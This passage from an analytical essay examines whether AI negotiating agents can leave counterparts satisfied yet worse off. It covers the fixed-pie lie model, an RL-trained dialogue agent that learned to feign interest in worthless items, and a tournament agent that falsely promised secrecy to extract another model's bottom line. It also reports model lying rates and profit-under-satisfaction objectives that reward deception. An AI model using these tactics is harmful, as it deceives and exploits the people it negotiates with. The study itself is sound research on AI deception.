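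If welfare is feeling, the buyer's mistake about the seller's minimum does no harm by itself, and the pleasure of the concession counts in full for as long as it lasts. But whatever the 60 would have bought counts too. The buyer may eat out a little less over the next few months and won't connect that with the bicycle, so their answer to a question about the deal will leave out that loss. A high satisfaction score therefore cannot show that the buyer lost nothing. Finding out whether the buyer was better off overall would require weighing the pleasure of the haggling against the missed dinners, which none of the questionnaire studies did.

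To find a buyer's informed view, it is more sensible to compare courses A and B, the two ways the seller might have sold the bicycle, than to compare the price with the lowest the seller would accept. A buyer who knew that the seller would take 600 would want to pay 601, and by that standard almost every price is a loss. Most buyers who knew all about both courses would presumably choose to pay 760.

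Some might not, as some of Huang's participants knowingly gave up earnings for a larger discount. On this view, a buyer who would knowingly pay 60 for the experience of haggling is no worse off in course B. But a buyer who knows that the seller planned all the concessions may enjoy the experience less.

*Reported Job Satisfaction* argues that people who report their satisfaction are expressing a preference among the available alternatives, given what they have since learned, rather than reporting an amount of pleasure. This fits the informed view better. On this interpretation, a buyer who gives the deal 5.3 out of 7 means something like "as far as I know, I chose well". New information about the alternatives can then change the score even if the deal and the buyer's tastes stay the same.

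### Asking again after disclosure

This suggests a practical test in which a researcher asks the buyer how satisfied they are after the deal, reveals the seller's reservation price, and asks again. The second answer would be useful to designers of negotiating agents. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) includes the counterpart's subjective value among the outcomes that such agents could maximise, but a score taken before the disclosure cannot show whether the buyer was treated well or pleasantly deceived.

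The test has to compare the two courses after disclosure, because a fall in satisfaction alone would not show that the buyer had been exploited. In Novemsky and Schweitzer's coin scenario, even an equal split disappointed buyers who knew about it. Disclosure would probably disappoint buyers in course A too, since the seller there could also have gone down to 600. The invented scores below continue the earlier example, in which buyers started out happier with the worse deal.

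| | Before disclosure | After, if the reversal survives | After, if it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course A (pays 760) | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Course B (pays 820) | 5.3 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

If buyers still prefer the conceding seller after learning how much further the price could have fallen, that would be good evidence that the concession gave them something they value. If the preference disappears, their greater satisfaction depended on not knowing. The experiment should also include buyers who answer twice without learning anything in between, because people may change their answers just because they are asked again.

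A variation would isolate the effect of the false belief. The experimenter gives half the sellers a minimum of 600 and the other half a minimum of 800, but all of them follow the script of course B, so every buyer sees the same offers and pays 820. The belief that they captured 90 per cent of the surplus is true only for buyers whose seller had a minimum of 800. Any difference between the two groups of buyers after disclosure must come from what they learned, since everything before it was identical.

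Someone who equates welfare with feeling could object that the disclosure itself made these buyers worse off and that the researcher should have left them alone. The test cannot answer that objection, but the researcher could learn more about what an informed buyer would want by asking directly: "Knowing the seller's minimum and that the seller planned the concession, would you rather have had this negotiation at 820 or a firm price of 760?" A buyer who is disappointed by the disclosure can still choose 820.

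The inventory's separate questions provide a further check. Learning the seller's minimum should affect whether buyers feel they lost, how they see the balance between their outcome and the seller's, and perhaps how far they trust the seller. It should not affect whether they think they followed their own principles. If that score also falls, the disclosure may simply have put them in a bad mood.

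## A model and test of an agent that feigns a concession

If learning the seller's minimum would make a buyer much less satisfied, the buyer's satisfaction depends on a false belief. *The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) works out which false belief a negotiator would gain most by creating. The negotiator in its model pretends to want something worthless, so that giving it up looks like a sacrifice.

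People were using this tactic long before anyone modelled it. In *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, O'Connor and Carnevale (1997) studied negotiations in which both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, often without realising it. In 28 per cent of the negotiations, a negotiator pretended to want the opposite to gain an advantage on other issues. Some stated this false preference outright, while others hid their interest when they received a favourable offer. The strategy led to good results, and they found that ambition predicted those results better than an accurate reading of the other side did.

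### A basket of fruit

Gratch and colleagues illustrate the idea with a man and a woman dividing three apples and three oranges. He values each fruit at 5 dollars, while she values each apple at 10 dollars and the oranges at nothing. If they fail to agree, neither gets any fruit.

If both are honest, he takes the oranges and one apple, she takes two apples, and each gains 20 dollars. But suppose she says she likes all the fruit equally. He now thinks three pieces each is fair, and she pretends to make a concession by giving up the oranges in return for the apples.

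| | He receives | She receives | His gain | Her gain | Her gain, as he sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, even deal | 3 oranges, 1 apple | 2 apples | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| She feigns interest in oranges | 3 oranges | 3 apples | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Same division, but she is honest | 3 oranges | 3 apples | 15 | 30 | 30 |

This staged concession costs him 5 dollars compared with the honest deal, but he sees no reason to object. As far as he can tell, they have gained equally, and any further swap that helped one of them would hurt the other.

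The lie raises their combined gain from 40 to 45 because the third apple is worth more to her than to him. If they could have used money, she could have bought that apple from him openly for 7 dollars, and both would have done better than in the honest deal.

### The objective and the constraint

In the misrepresentation game, a negotiator must first learn what the other side wants without revealing their own preferences, and then choose false preferences to report. The best false preferences maximise the negotiator's real payoff while the other side still believes that the deal is fair and efficient. "Fair" here means that the two sides gain as equally as possible, and "efficient" means that no change could help one side without hurting the other.

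In symbols, let *aᵢ* be how much the liar really values a unit of item *i*, *fᵢ* how much the liar claims to value it, and *bᵢ* how much the other person values it. There are *Lᵢ* units of each item, of which the liar gets *xᵢ* and the other person gets *yᵢ*. The liar chooses the claims *f* to maximise

Σ *aᵢxᵢ*,

where the division is the one that maximises Σ *fᵢxᵢ* subject to

Σ *fᵢxᵢ* ≤ Σ *bᵢyᵢ*, *xᵢ* + *yᵢ* ≤ *Lᵢ*, and *xᵢ*, *yᵢ* ≥ 0.

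The first condition, fairness, requires that the liar not appear to gain more than the other person. It uses the false values *f* and determines what the other person will accept, while the liar's actual gain depends on the true values *a*. The other conditions only prevent the two from dividing up more than there is.

The model also restricts what a liar may claim. Each side ranks the items, and the ranks set the weights, so with five items the favourite counts for 5 and the least wanted for 1. A liar can change the order but not the overall scale. Without a limit like this, the woman could say that any fruit was worth only a few cents to her, so she needed nearly all of it to gain as much as he did.

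Lies about scale do help the liar in other models. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, a program that has to rearrange blocks understates how much work it would need to do to reach its goal alone, and so gets less of the shared work. Gratch and colleagues also leave out lies about what a negotiator would get if the talks failed. Their model therefore does not cover a bicycle seller who hides a low minimum price, but it does show that such a seller and the woman who feigns an interest in oranges both get better terms by controlling what the other person compares those terms with.

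The fruit example breaks the ranking rule, since his values are equal and one of hers is zero. The lie is still the best she could tell, because she gets every apple and wants nothing else.

### Why the best lie is to want the same things

A negotiator tells the *fixed-pie lie* by claiming to have exactly the same preferences as the other side. Gratch and colleagues cite Nguyen's proof that no other lie does better if the liar knows the other side's ranking of the items and there are equal amounts of each.

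The reason is fairly simple when the items can be divided finely. If there is one unit of each of five items and each person's weights add up to 15, splitting every item in half appears to give each side 7.5, whatever the liar claims. A fair and efficient deal can't look worse than that to either side, so the other person always gets at least 7.5. The fixed-pie lie leaves the other person with exactly 7.5. It also makes every division with that result look equally good, so the liar can pick the one that is actually worth the most to them.

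The gain is largest when the two sides want different things. If their rankings are exactly opposite, an honest deal gives each person a share worth 10.5, made up of their two favourite items and half of the middle one. With the fixed-pie lie, the liar can take the three items the other person values least and three-eighths of the next, which gives the liar 12.75 and the other person 7.5. Unlike in the fruit example, the lie also reduces the total value, from 21 to 20.25.

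Gratch and colleagues compared lying with honesty for all 14,400 combinations of two negotiators' rankings of five items. When the items were divisible, the liar always did better than an honest negotiator would have, except when the two sides' rankings really were identical and the claim was therefore true. When each item had to go entirely to one side, the liar sometimes gained nothing but never did worse than by being honest.

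The lie is also easy to believe. People tend to enter a negotiation assuming that the other side's interests are directly opposed to their own (the fixed-pie bias), so a counterpart who claims to want all the same things confirms what they expected.

### Learning preferences while appearing to share one's own

An agent that doesn't know how the other person ranks the items has to ask. But people expect to hear the agent's preferences in return, and an early lie about them can hurt the agent. If it claims to like apples best and then learns that the person likes them least, it must either accept apples it doesn't want or take back what it said.

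Gratch and colleagues' agent asks which of two items the person prefers. It chooses questions by minimax regret, to reduce the most it could lose by guessing the rest of the person's ranking wrong. In their example, the agent prefers pears to bananas and bananas to apples, and the person says they prefer apples to bananas. Apples come first in two of the three rankings that remain possible. In those two, the agent can offer the person the one apple and keep the rest, a split that looks like 3 points each but is worth 5 to the agent. In the third, pears come first, and the person would reject that offer as unfair. Another question could settle which fruit the person ranks first.

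After each answer, the agent claims the same preference, so if the person likes apples better than oranges, the agent says it does too. This satisfies the expectation of a fair exchange without telling the person anything true about the agent. Because the agent never speaks first, its claims always form the same ranking as the person's.

In simulations where the two sides ranked five items in opposite order, this echoing did better than honesty when the agent asked only a few questions, and better than any alternative when it asked enough to learn the full ranking. For some numbers of questions in between, honesty did better. A rival method, in which the agent offered the least useful information it could, did worse than echoing overall but left the agent free to be honest later. Both results depend on a simulated person who always told the truth and accepted any offer that looked fair.

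### The experiment with people

Gratch and colleagues recruited 75 participants online to test whether people would be fooled. Each participant read a dialogue about dividing a basket of fruit and imagined being one of the two negotiators. The final offer was the same in every version of the dialogue. In one version the opponent echoed the participant's preferences, in another it stated its real preferences, and in a third it asked questions but revealed nothing.

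| What the opponent said | Accepted | Fairness (1 to 5) | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-pie lie | 88% | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Honest preferences | 58% | 2.81 | 3.12 | 3.04 |
| Nothing | 56% | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.19 |

People were significantly more likely to accept the offer after the lie, and they thought the offer was fairer. Trust hardly differed, so the lying agent did not seem more honest than the others.

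The paper's results do not quite establish the claim in its introduction that people were more satisfied with a deal from a lying agent than with the same deal from an honest one. The difference in satisfaction was not significant when the lying agent was compared with either an honest agent (p = .065) or a silent one (p = .091). The averages do point that way, and with about 26 people in each group, a real effect of this size could easily miss significance. But the secure findings concern acceptance and perceived fairness.

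The numbers given for the acceptance tests imply groups of 26, 26 and 27, which makes 79 people, not 75. Each person saw only one version, but the tests on the ratings have degrees of freedom that fit a design in which the same people saw both, so their p-values are approximate.

The honest opponent in this experiment told the truth and then made the same lopsided offer as the liar, as in the last row of the fruit table. The experiment therefore shows that a lie makes a greedy offer more acceptable, but it does not compare the lie with an honest, even deal. Testing for a reversal, in which people prefer 15 dollars from a liar to 20 from an honest negotiator, would require that comparison.

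The acceptance rates do show why a greedy negotiator would want to lie. If these rates applied to the fruit example, the liar would gain 30 dollars 88 per cent of the time, or 26.4 dollars on average. An honest negotiator who demanded all the apples would average only 17.4 dollars, less than the 20 dollars from an even deal that the other side was sure to accept. In this case, a greedy negotiator does better than an even deal only if the other person doesn't recognise the greed.

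*These Machines Want to Make You a Deal* (Good, 2016), a University of Southern California press release, describes a version in which the computer reluctantly accepts an even split of the fruit, saying, "I'm not happy, but I want to be fair." Given the computer's false preference, the line makes accepting the split look like a sacrifice. The press release presents the study as live bargaining, but the paper describes a dialogue that participants read.

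### Tests in real negotiations

A script leaves out much of what could go wrong for a liar, such as awkward questions and counteroffers. Nazari, Lucas and Gratch (2017), in *Fixed-pie Lie in Action*, had agents use the tactic against people in live online negotiations. The lying agent won more points and still appeared fair and honest. In a second study, the researchers tested how far such agents could push. The agents gained a lot in the short term but left people unhappy and unsatisfied.

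The second result suggests that the lie can keep victims content with a moderately bad deal but not with an extremely bad one. An agent that wanted its counterparts to stay satisfied would therefore have to take less than it could.

Human liars seem to behave much as the model predicts. In *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, Nazari and Gratch tested the model on a large collection of recorded face-to-face negotiations and found that it captured how dishonest negotiators won while seeming fair, even in unstructured conversation. They also found that the liars gave off signals that software could use to detect them. These signals may come from nerves or carelessness, so an agent would not necessarily give off the same ones.

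An agent can also feign a concession without lying about its preferences. In *Welcome to the Real World*, Mell, Lucas and Gratch (2018) had 225 people spend up to ten minutes dividing 20 items with one of four agents. Two of the agents opened by demanding nearly everything and gradually lowered their demands as people kept pushing. The other two made fair offers throughout. All four answered questions about their preferences truthfully.

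The tough agents earned 36.6 points on average, compared with 32.1 for the fair ones. People earned 24.7 against the tough agents and 30.1 against the fair ones. The combined totals were almost the same, so the tough strategy mostly moved points from people to agents. Whether the agent was friendly or rude made no significant difference. The high opening may not explain the whole gap, since the fair agents also took more notice of what people said they wanted.

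Mell and colleagues were mainly interested in how people behaved after the negotiation. Participants who had faced a tough agent were more willing to let their own agent deceive others, even though the tough agent had not deceived them. If this holds in real negotiations, hard bargaining by one firm's agents could lead other people to use dishonest ones.

### A dialogue agent that learned the tactic

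Gratch and colleagues designed their agent to lie. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook (2017) found that an agent could arrive at the same tactic by itself. They collected 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of people divided books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items that added up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

The team first trained a model to imitate these conversations, which produced a fluent negotiator that compromised too easily. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and adjusts towards whatever earns the most reward, in this case its own score. They also had it plan ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each possible message. People in the original dialogues had mostly been honest, so a model that only imitated them would seldom say anything deceptive,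 but training and planning for a higher score did not discourage deception.

Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" in which the agent showed interest in a worthless item and later conceded it as a compromise. They don't give a rate, or any measure of how satisfied people were. In their example, the items are four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats are worth anything to the agent. It first offers the person the ball in return for everything else. When the person refuses, it says it needs the hats and the person can have the rest. The person agrees, and the agent scores 10 to the person's 6.

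This example shows that an agent can learn to feign a concession, but not that doing so harmed the person, who probably lost nothing. If each had taken one hat and the person had also kept the books and the ball, the person would have scored 8 and the agent 5. The fairness standard in Gratch and colleagues' model gives priority to the side with the lower score, so 10 and 6 is the better division, and an honest pair would have reached it too.

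Training for points did not raise the agent's overall score against people either. It averaged 8.0 points in completed deals, compared with 6.2 for the imitator, but it reached a deal only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent. With failed talks counted as zero, the agent averaged 4.6 points and the imitator 4.7. People often preferred getting nothing to giving in to an opponent that kept repeating its demand. The agent had practised against a copy of the imitator, which gave in more easily than people do.

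### Profit with a condition on satisfaction

An agent that loses deals by annoying people needs some incentive not to annoy them. A firm might therefore train its agent to maximise profit on condition that counterparts report a certain level of satisfaction:

maximise average profit, subject to average satisfaction ≥ *s*.

This has the same structure as the misrepresentation game. Profit depends on the real terms, but the condition depends on what the counterpart thinks of them. An agent can meet the condition by offering better terms, which costs money, or by making the same terms look better, which may cost nothing. If training rewards only profit and the satisfaction score, it will favour the cheaper method wherever the agent can find it. In the fruit example, a woman who must leave the man believing that they gained equally can keep 20 dollars if she is honest and 30 if she lies, so she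 has a reason to lie even if nobody tells her to.

The condition would still help the counterpart by discouraging the extreme demands that left people unhappy in *Fixed-pie Lie in Action*. But an agent that demands as much as it can without lowering satisfaction below *s* will tend to leave people content with a worse outcome.

The shared structure does not determine how far this happens. Satisfaction has to respond to beliefs that the agent can change, and Gratch and colleagues' experiment provides weaker evidence for that than it does on acceptance. The agent also has to be capable of the tactic. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that two language models understood the other side's priorities accurately but did not reliably benefit from that understanding.

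Even the requirement that the other side agree to a deal creates a mild form of the same incentive. *IB-RL* (2026) instructs a language model playing Lewis and colleagues' game that its reward comes solely from its own items, that a moderate deal is better than none, and that it should "concede low-value items strategically". An honest negotiator could follow this advice to both sides' benefit. It becomes a fixed-pie lie only if the agent pretends that the items are valuable to it, a distinction the quoted advice does not mention.

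A developer could penalise false beliefs instead of dissatisfaction. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, did this with a model that had to persuade a buyer to view a house. They measured how much further the buyer's beliefs were from the truth after the conversation than before it, and reduced the model's reward accordingly. The trained model scored 0.11 on this measure, 77.6 per cent lower than the 0.49 scored by a standard version of the same model. Its task score was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, but Abdulhai and colleagues do not consider this a significant sacrifice.

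That method requires someone to know the truth about the house or, in a negotiation, what the agent's principal really wants. The firm that trains the agent knows this but may not want to use that knowledge, and professional rules might not require it to. Gratch and colleagues note that the American Bar Association forbids lawyers to knowingly misrepresent facts, but does not count statements about price or value in a negotiation as facts.

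### Proposing the reverse deal

A negotiator can test a counterpart's claimed preference by proposing the reverse of the counterpart's offer. In the fruit example, Gratch and colleagues suggest that the man offer to take the apples and give the woman the oranges. If she really likes all fruit equally, she should not mind. But her gain would fall from 30 dollars to nothing, so she must either accept a basket that is worthless to her or explain why she wants the apples.

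The proposal costs him nothing, because he gains 15 dollars either way. It is harder for someone with preferences among the items, because they would have to construct a second deal that was as good as the first for them and, judging by the other side's claims, for the other side. A refusal also doesn't prove that the woman lied. She might say that she has already promised the apples to somebody, and he would have to decide whether to believe her.

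The test does not work when price is the only issue. When the bicycle seller comes down from 1,100 to 820, the buyer has nothing to propose swapping, because both sides value money and neither pretends otherwise. The buyer could test the seller's limit only by offering less and being willing to leave.

Comparing notes may work better against an agent that bargains with many people. An agent using the fixed-pie lie claims to have the same priorities as each counterpart, so if two suppliers had different priorities, it would tell one that delivery dates mattered most and the other that payment terms did. Gratch and colleagues point out that customers could uncover a company's deception this way. But suppliers are often competitors, and may be reluctant to tell each other what they said in a negotiation.

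Software could also do some of the checking. *Should I Trust You?* describes a method for detecting deception in Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances. The method extracts the deal a player proposes, estimates what it is worth to each side, and combines this with features of the wording. In Diplomacy, everyone can see the board and work out roughly what each player stands to gain, but a supplier facing a purchasing agent would first have to guess what the agent's principal wanted, which the fixed-pie lie conceals.

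## Experiments with language-model negotiators

Most of the negotiating agents in the last section followed a script or were trained on one small game. A language model, which learns to write replies from large amounts of text, can bargain over almost anything once someone describes the situation. To leave people satisfied but worse off, it would need to please them and claim a larger share of the surplus in the same negotiation. Most experiments test only one of these abilities, or test them on other models instead of people.

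### A tournament between AI agents

In February 2025, researchers at MIT held a competition in which 278 entrants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for AI negotiators. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 180,098 negotiations that followed, and a later version appeared in *PNAS* in 2026. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over the price of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract, and each agent met every other agent in both roles. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so differences in their results came mainly from the prompts. They were much weaker than current agents.

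The organisers scored agents on the value they claimed, the value they created jointly, the number of messages they needed, and the counterpart's subjective value. Entrants therefore had a reason to build agents that claimed a lot of value and still left the other side pleased. A firm would create a similar incentive if it trained an agent for profit and required that counterparts report being satisfied.

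Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and sympathetic) and for dominance (pushing for one's own interests). One of the researchers separately rated a fifth of the prompts and largely agreed with GPT-4.5's ratings.

Over all negotiations, warm agents earned more than cold ones because they closed more deals, and they left their counterparts with higher subjective value. But when a multi-issue negotiation ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Some invented figures show how both can be true. Failed talks were worth 500 points to each side, so an agent that reaches a deal in 75 per cent of its negotiations, at 2,300 points each, averages 1,850 points, while one that reaches a deal in 60 per cent, at 2,450 points each, averages 1,670.

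The counterparts of warm agents were more satisfied and probably also better off. Warmth made no significant difference to the total value of a completed deal, so the points that warm agents gave up presumably went to their counterparts.

Dominance is more worrying because it had no significant effect on counterparts' satisfaction, even though dominant agents claimed more in the deals they made. In price bargaining, they came out ahead even counting their failed talks. Each dollar the seller gains in a chair sale is a dollar the buyer loses, so counterparts' satisfaction seems insensitive to those losses. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no sign that the effects of warmth and dominance depended on each other, which suggests that a warm agent could become more dominant, and take more, without lowering its counterparts' ratings. After the first set of results, the 157 entrants who competed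 in both rounds moved partly in this direction, writing prompts that were more dominant but also less warm.

### Therapist 2.0 and its rivals

The entry "Therapist 2.0" scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its prompt told the agent that it was a therapist, not a negotiator, and that building rapport mattered more than anything else. The agent was to label the other side's feelings, compliment them and ask why they wanted what they wanted, then use the answers to "get every drop of value you can out of this deal." It was also told to ignore the other side's first offer, open with an extreme one, and persuade them that the agent's offers were good for them.

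According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the agent did well at reaching deals, claiming value, creating value and satisfying its counterparts. Católica Lisbon reports that the agent scored highest of any entry on counterpart subjective value.

Vaccaro and colleagues published sample transcripts of the chair sale. The buyer could get a similar chair from a shop for 120 dollars and the seller could return this one for 40, so the surplus was 80 dollars.

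| Seller | Prices the seller asked | Agreed price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist 2.0 | 150, 135, 130, 128, 126 | 126, with a cushion | 86, less the cushion | −6, plus the cushion |
| NegoMate | 120, 110 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Mr. Nice Guy | 100, 90, 85 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| The Art of the Deal | 150, 140 | None | 0 | 0 |

Therapist 2.0 lowered its price by 24 dollars and still sold the chair for more than the buyer should have paid. Its concessions shrank from 15 dollars to 5 and then 2, which suggested it was close to its limit, although it could have gone down to 40 dollars. The buyer had mentioned the shop's price in its first message but still called 126 dollars "a great compromise". The buyer would have done better to walk away unless the cushion was worth at least 6 dollars.

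This is what people fear from AI negotiators, except that the buyer was also a language model. It apparently stopped taking its own alternative into account, and its enthusiasm may have been just polite phrasing. The transcripts are also single examples against different opponents, so they don't show how much each agent usually earned.

NegoMate, which won the competition, was prompted to write down an opening stance, a concession plan and a bottom line before it bargained. In the chair sale, it planned to go down to 100 dollars but no further. A developer can use a written plan to check whether a concession was staged, which isn't possible from the bicycle seller's offers. The counterpart can't do this if the agent hides the plan. NegoMate earned the most points in the multi-issue negotiations, and its counterparts reported the second-highest subjective value. They did not necessarily do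 worse as a result of its high score, since NegoMate also ranked third for creating value.

An agent called "Inject+Voss" exploited a weakness of language models by asking the other agent to list its offers, including its best and final one, and falsely promising that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. It ranked second for value claimed but in the bottom 12 per cent for counterpart subjective value, so the ratings did reflect some kinds of exploitation.

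### Who supplied the satisfaction scores

AI agents answered the Subjective Value Inventory on behalf of the counterparts in the tournament, so the scores do not record any person's satisfaction with a deal. To check whether such answers resemble people's, Vaccaro and colleagues took transcripts from an earlier study in which people had negotiated with other people or with an AI. They asked a model to take each person's role, read the transcript and fill in the questionnaire. The model's scores correlated with the people's own at r = .576 across 228 cases.

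The model's scores therefore account for about a third of the variation in people's scores. Vaccaro and colleagues overstate this result when they take it as evidence that their findings carry over to negotiations involving people. A model could match human ratings fairly well just by recognising which negotiations went badly, and still misjudge how people feel about a concession or a high price. It might also give more weight to courtesy than people do. In the tournament, agents that expressed more gratitude and used more positive language received higher ratings, which may partly reflect how models rate polite text.

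The tournament therefore shows that language models can please other models and claim value from them, and that some prompts lead them to do both, but not that they can please people. In a later paper, Vaccaro and Curhan list it as an unresolved question whether people react to warmth and dominance in an AI agent as they would in a person.

Even if people react to warmth, an agent may not always need it. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Jared Curhan's caution that someone with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side is cold. An agent facing such a person could claim a large share without trying to please them.

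### How much models claim from people

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 against business students who had just completed a negotiation course. In one exercise, the student sold a property to the model. In the 68 sessions they analysed, GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent of the surplus on average, leaving the students 39.7 per cent. A bicycle seller who took the same share as GPT-5 would get 841 for the bicycle, compared with 820 in course B.

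The model's advantage was statistically significant, but it may not have come entirely from skill. Students always played the seller, so if the exercise favoured buyers, GPT-5 would have benefited from that. A group of students who bought from other students would have shown how much of the gap was due to the role.

In a second exercise, Zhu and colleagues randomly assigned the roles in 40 sessions about a job offer with several terms. The students, who had just been coached on this kind of negotiation, took 53.8 per cent of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2 per cent, a difference that was not significant. Together, the two exercises are good evidence that a language model can claim value from trained people, at least when they are negotiating only a price. Zhu and colleagues measured the students' outcomes but not their satisfaction.

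Zhu and colleagues also had 13 models negotiate with each other and used AI judges to rate their honesty and reputation. On average, models that lied more than their opponents took slightly larger shares, and models with better reputations than their opponents took slightly smaller ones. A difference of one standard deviation in either corresponded to about two percentage points of share. GPT-5, however, had one of the best reputations and was also the strongest at bargaining over a single price. These reputation scores, like the satisfaction scores in the MIT competition, came from models.

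Models often lied more when price was the only issue. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied in 50.4 per cent of these cases and in 23.3 per cent of cases with several terms. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a seller negotiating only on price relies on claims about costs or rival offers that the other side cannot check.

Most of the models almost never made the mistake that the chair buyer made against Therapist 2.0, which was to accept a deal worse than the available alternative. Only four made it in more than 1 per cent of cases, so firms whose purchasing agents use better models are less exposed to it.

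### How people treat an AI that makes offers

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, studied how people behave when they bargain with AI. Participants in a laboratory in Osaka bargained over 100 points with either another participant or an agent based on GPT. The first player made an offer. If the second player refused it, they made a counteroffer, and if the first player refused that, the first player made a final offer. Each point was initially worth 40 yen, but each refusal cut its value to 60 per cent of the previous level for the first player and 40 per cent for the second.

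It is possible to work out what two purely selfish players would do by starting from the end:

- In the last stage, the second player would accept almost nothing, so the first player could take all 100 points. After two delays these are worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.
- In the middle stage, the second player must therefore offer the first player 60 points, which are worth 60 × 0.6 = 36. The second player keeps 40 points, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16.
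- At the start, the first player can offer 16 points and keep 84, and the second player has no reason to refuse.

People usually object to such lopsided offers, and the experiment tested whether they object as much when the other side is a machine. People who made offers were less generous to the AI than to a person, and players in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* likewise made lower offers to opponents labelled as AI. But people who received an unfair offer were about as willing to accept it from the AI as from a person.

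In a third condition, the AI's earnings could increase another participant's pay. People were then significantly more willing to accept unfair offers from the AI and reached agreement earlier, but they did not make significantly more generous offers themselves. This condition may be the most realistic of the three, because commercial agents usually act for somebody. An agent might get people to accept unfair terms more easily by mentioning who it works for, although they may feel less sympathy for a large company than for another participant.

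The experiment shows that people are not unusually resistant to unfair offers from an AI, which is limited evidence that an AI can claim value from them. The questionnaires covered participants' beliefs and backgrounds but not their satisfaction. Someone who accepts 20 points because refusing would leave them worse off may still be very dissatisfied.

Fu and colleagues also review an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which people played retailers who negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with language-model suppliers. The results mostly resembled those of negotiations between people. But when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange offers but not talk, the models got higher prices and shifted surplus to themselves.

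Two other studies in the review have different implications for staged concessions. Shen and Jin (2024) found that people adjusted their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. An inflated opening price might therefore be more believable if it came from software. However, Sondern and colleagues (2025) found that people who imagined negotiating a job with an AI expected to trust it less and to have lower subjective value than with a human employer. An AI agent may have to overcome these low expectations before its concessions satisfy people. Both studies used imagined negotiations, so neither shows the effect on people's financial outcomes.

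### How models and people concede

Models and people can reach similar results while conceding in different ways. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recruited 216 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player valued the chips differently and received their gains from trade as a cash bonus. The team then gave language models the same starting positions.

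Groups of people and groups of models gained about the same in total. The models made cautious, accommodating proposals that the other models usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. Yang and Nyarko cite the experiment as evidence that models give way in negotiations with people, but the experiment never had people and models play together. It therefore doesn't show whether models could please a person or claim value from one.

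Models also differ in how readily they give way. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compares people and several small OpenAI models in a sale at around $230,000. On a measure of how rigidly bargainers held their positions, people scored between 0.60 and 0.65. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.04, which suggests it yielded too early, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.71 as a seller. One model's habits are therefore a poor guide to what a firm's agent would do, especially since the firm can choose both the model and the prompt.

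### AI that helps the people who are negotiating

When an AI helps people negotiate, they can also prefer the kind of help that gets them worse results. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), Kehang Zhu and colleagues compared three kinds of help in a study of more than 200 people. An adviser suggested moves, a coach reviewed them, and a delegate negotiated in the person's place. According to Yang and Nyarko's summary, people preferred the adviser, which left them in control, but got better results with the delegate.

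People preferred the arrangement that earned them less, which resembles a reversal. But they were judging a kind of help rather than a deal, and may reasonably have accepted lower earnings to make their own decisions. The study is evidence that the help people like best need not be the most profitable for them. It is not evidence about whether an AI can exploit the person on the other side.

Yang and Nyarko's own experiment, in which an AI adviser proposed improvements to the finished sale of a web domain, is the best evidence that a language model can please people. One agent running on GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and seller separately and in confidence, and a second used the interviews to draft the proposal. Both sides accepted it in 65 of 75 pairs (86.7 per cent). Compared with the control group, satisfaction was 0.74 points higher, fairness ratings were 0.71 points higher, and people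 were happier with the process.

The adviser achieved this with almost no change to the price, proposing the same price as before in 73 of the 75 pairs and a lower one in the other two. It added other terms, which the pairs had seldom included themselves. It specified the timing or method of payment in 70 pairs and the details of the transfer in 65. Some proposals also included assurances about the domain or a promise of written documentation.

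The benign explanation is that people were more satisfied because these terms gave them better deals, in which case there was no gap between satisfaction and outcome. A buyer with a product to launch benefits from a fixed transfer date, and a seller who doesn't mind the date loses nothing by agreeing to it. The buyer might hide the deadline while the price is still open, for fear that the seller would charge more, but can safely reveal it once the price is settled. Acceptance also wasn't automatic, since at least one person refused in ten of the pairs.

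Nobody measured what the new terms were worth, however, and the sale was fictional, so no one depended on a transfer date. The instructions promised a bonus of up to $3 for a good agreement and said that terms other than price would count, so participants may have liked extra terms because they expected a larger bonus. The control group had no interview, and Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that people who had one may have been responding to the attention, or to an offer presented as good for both sides.

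Earlier software for improving finished deals calculated improvements from preferences that people had stated in advance. Its gains were easier to verify than the language model's, but people accepted them far less often. In a 2016 study by Gettinger and colleagues, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it.

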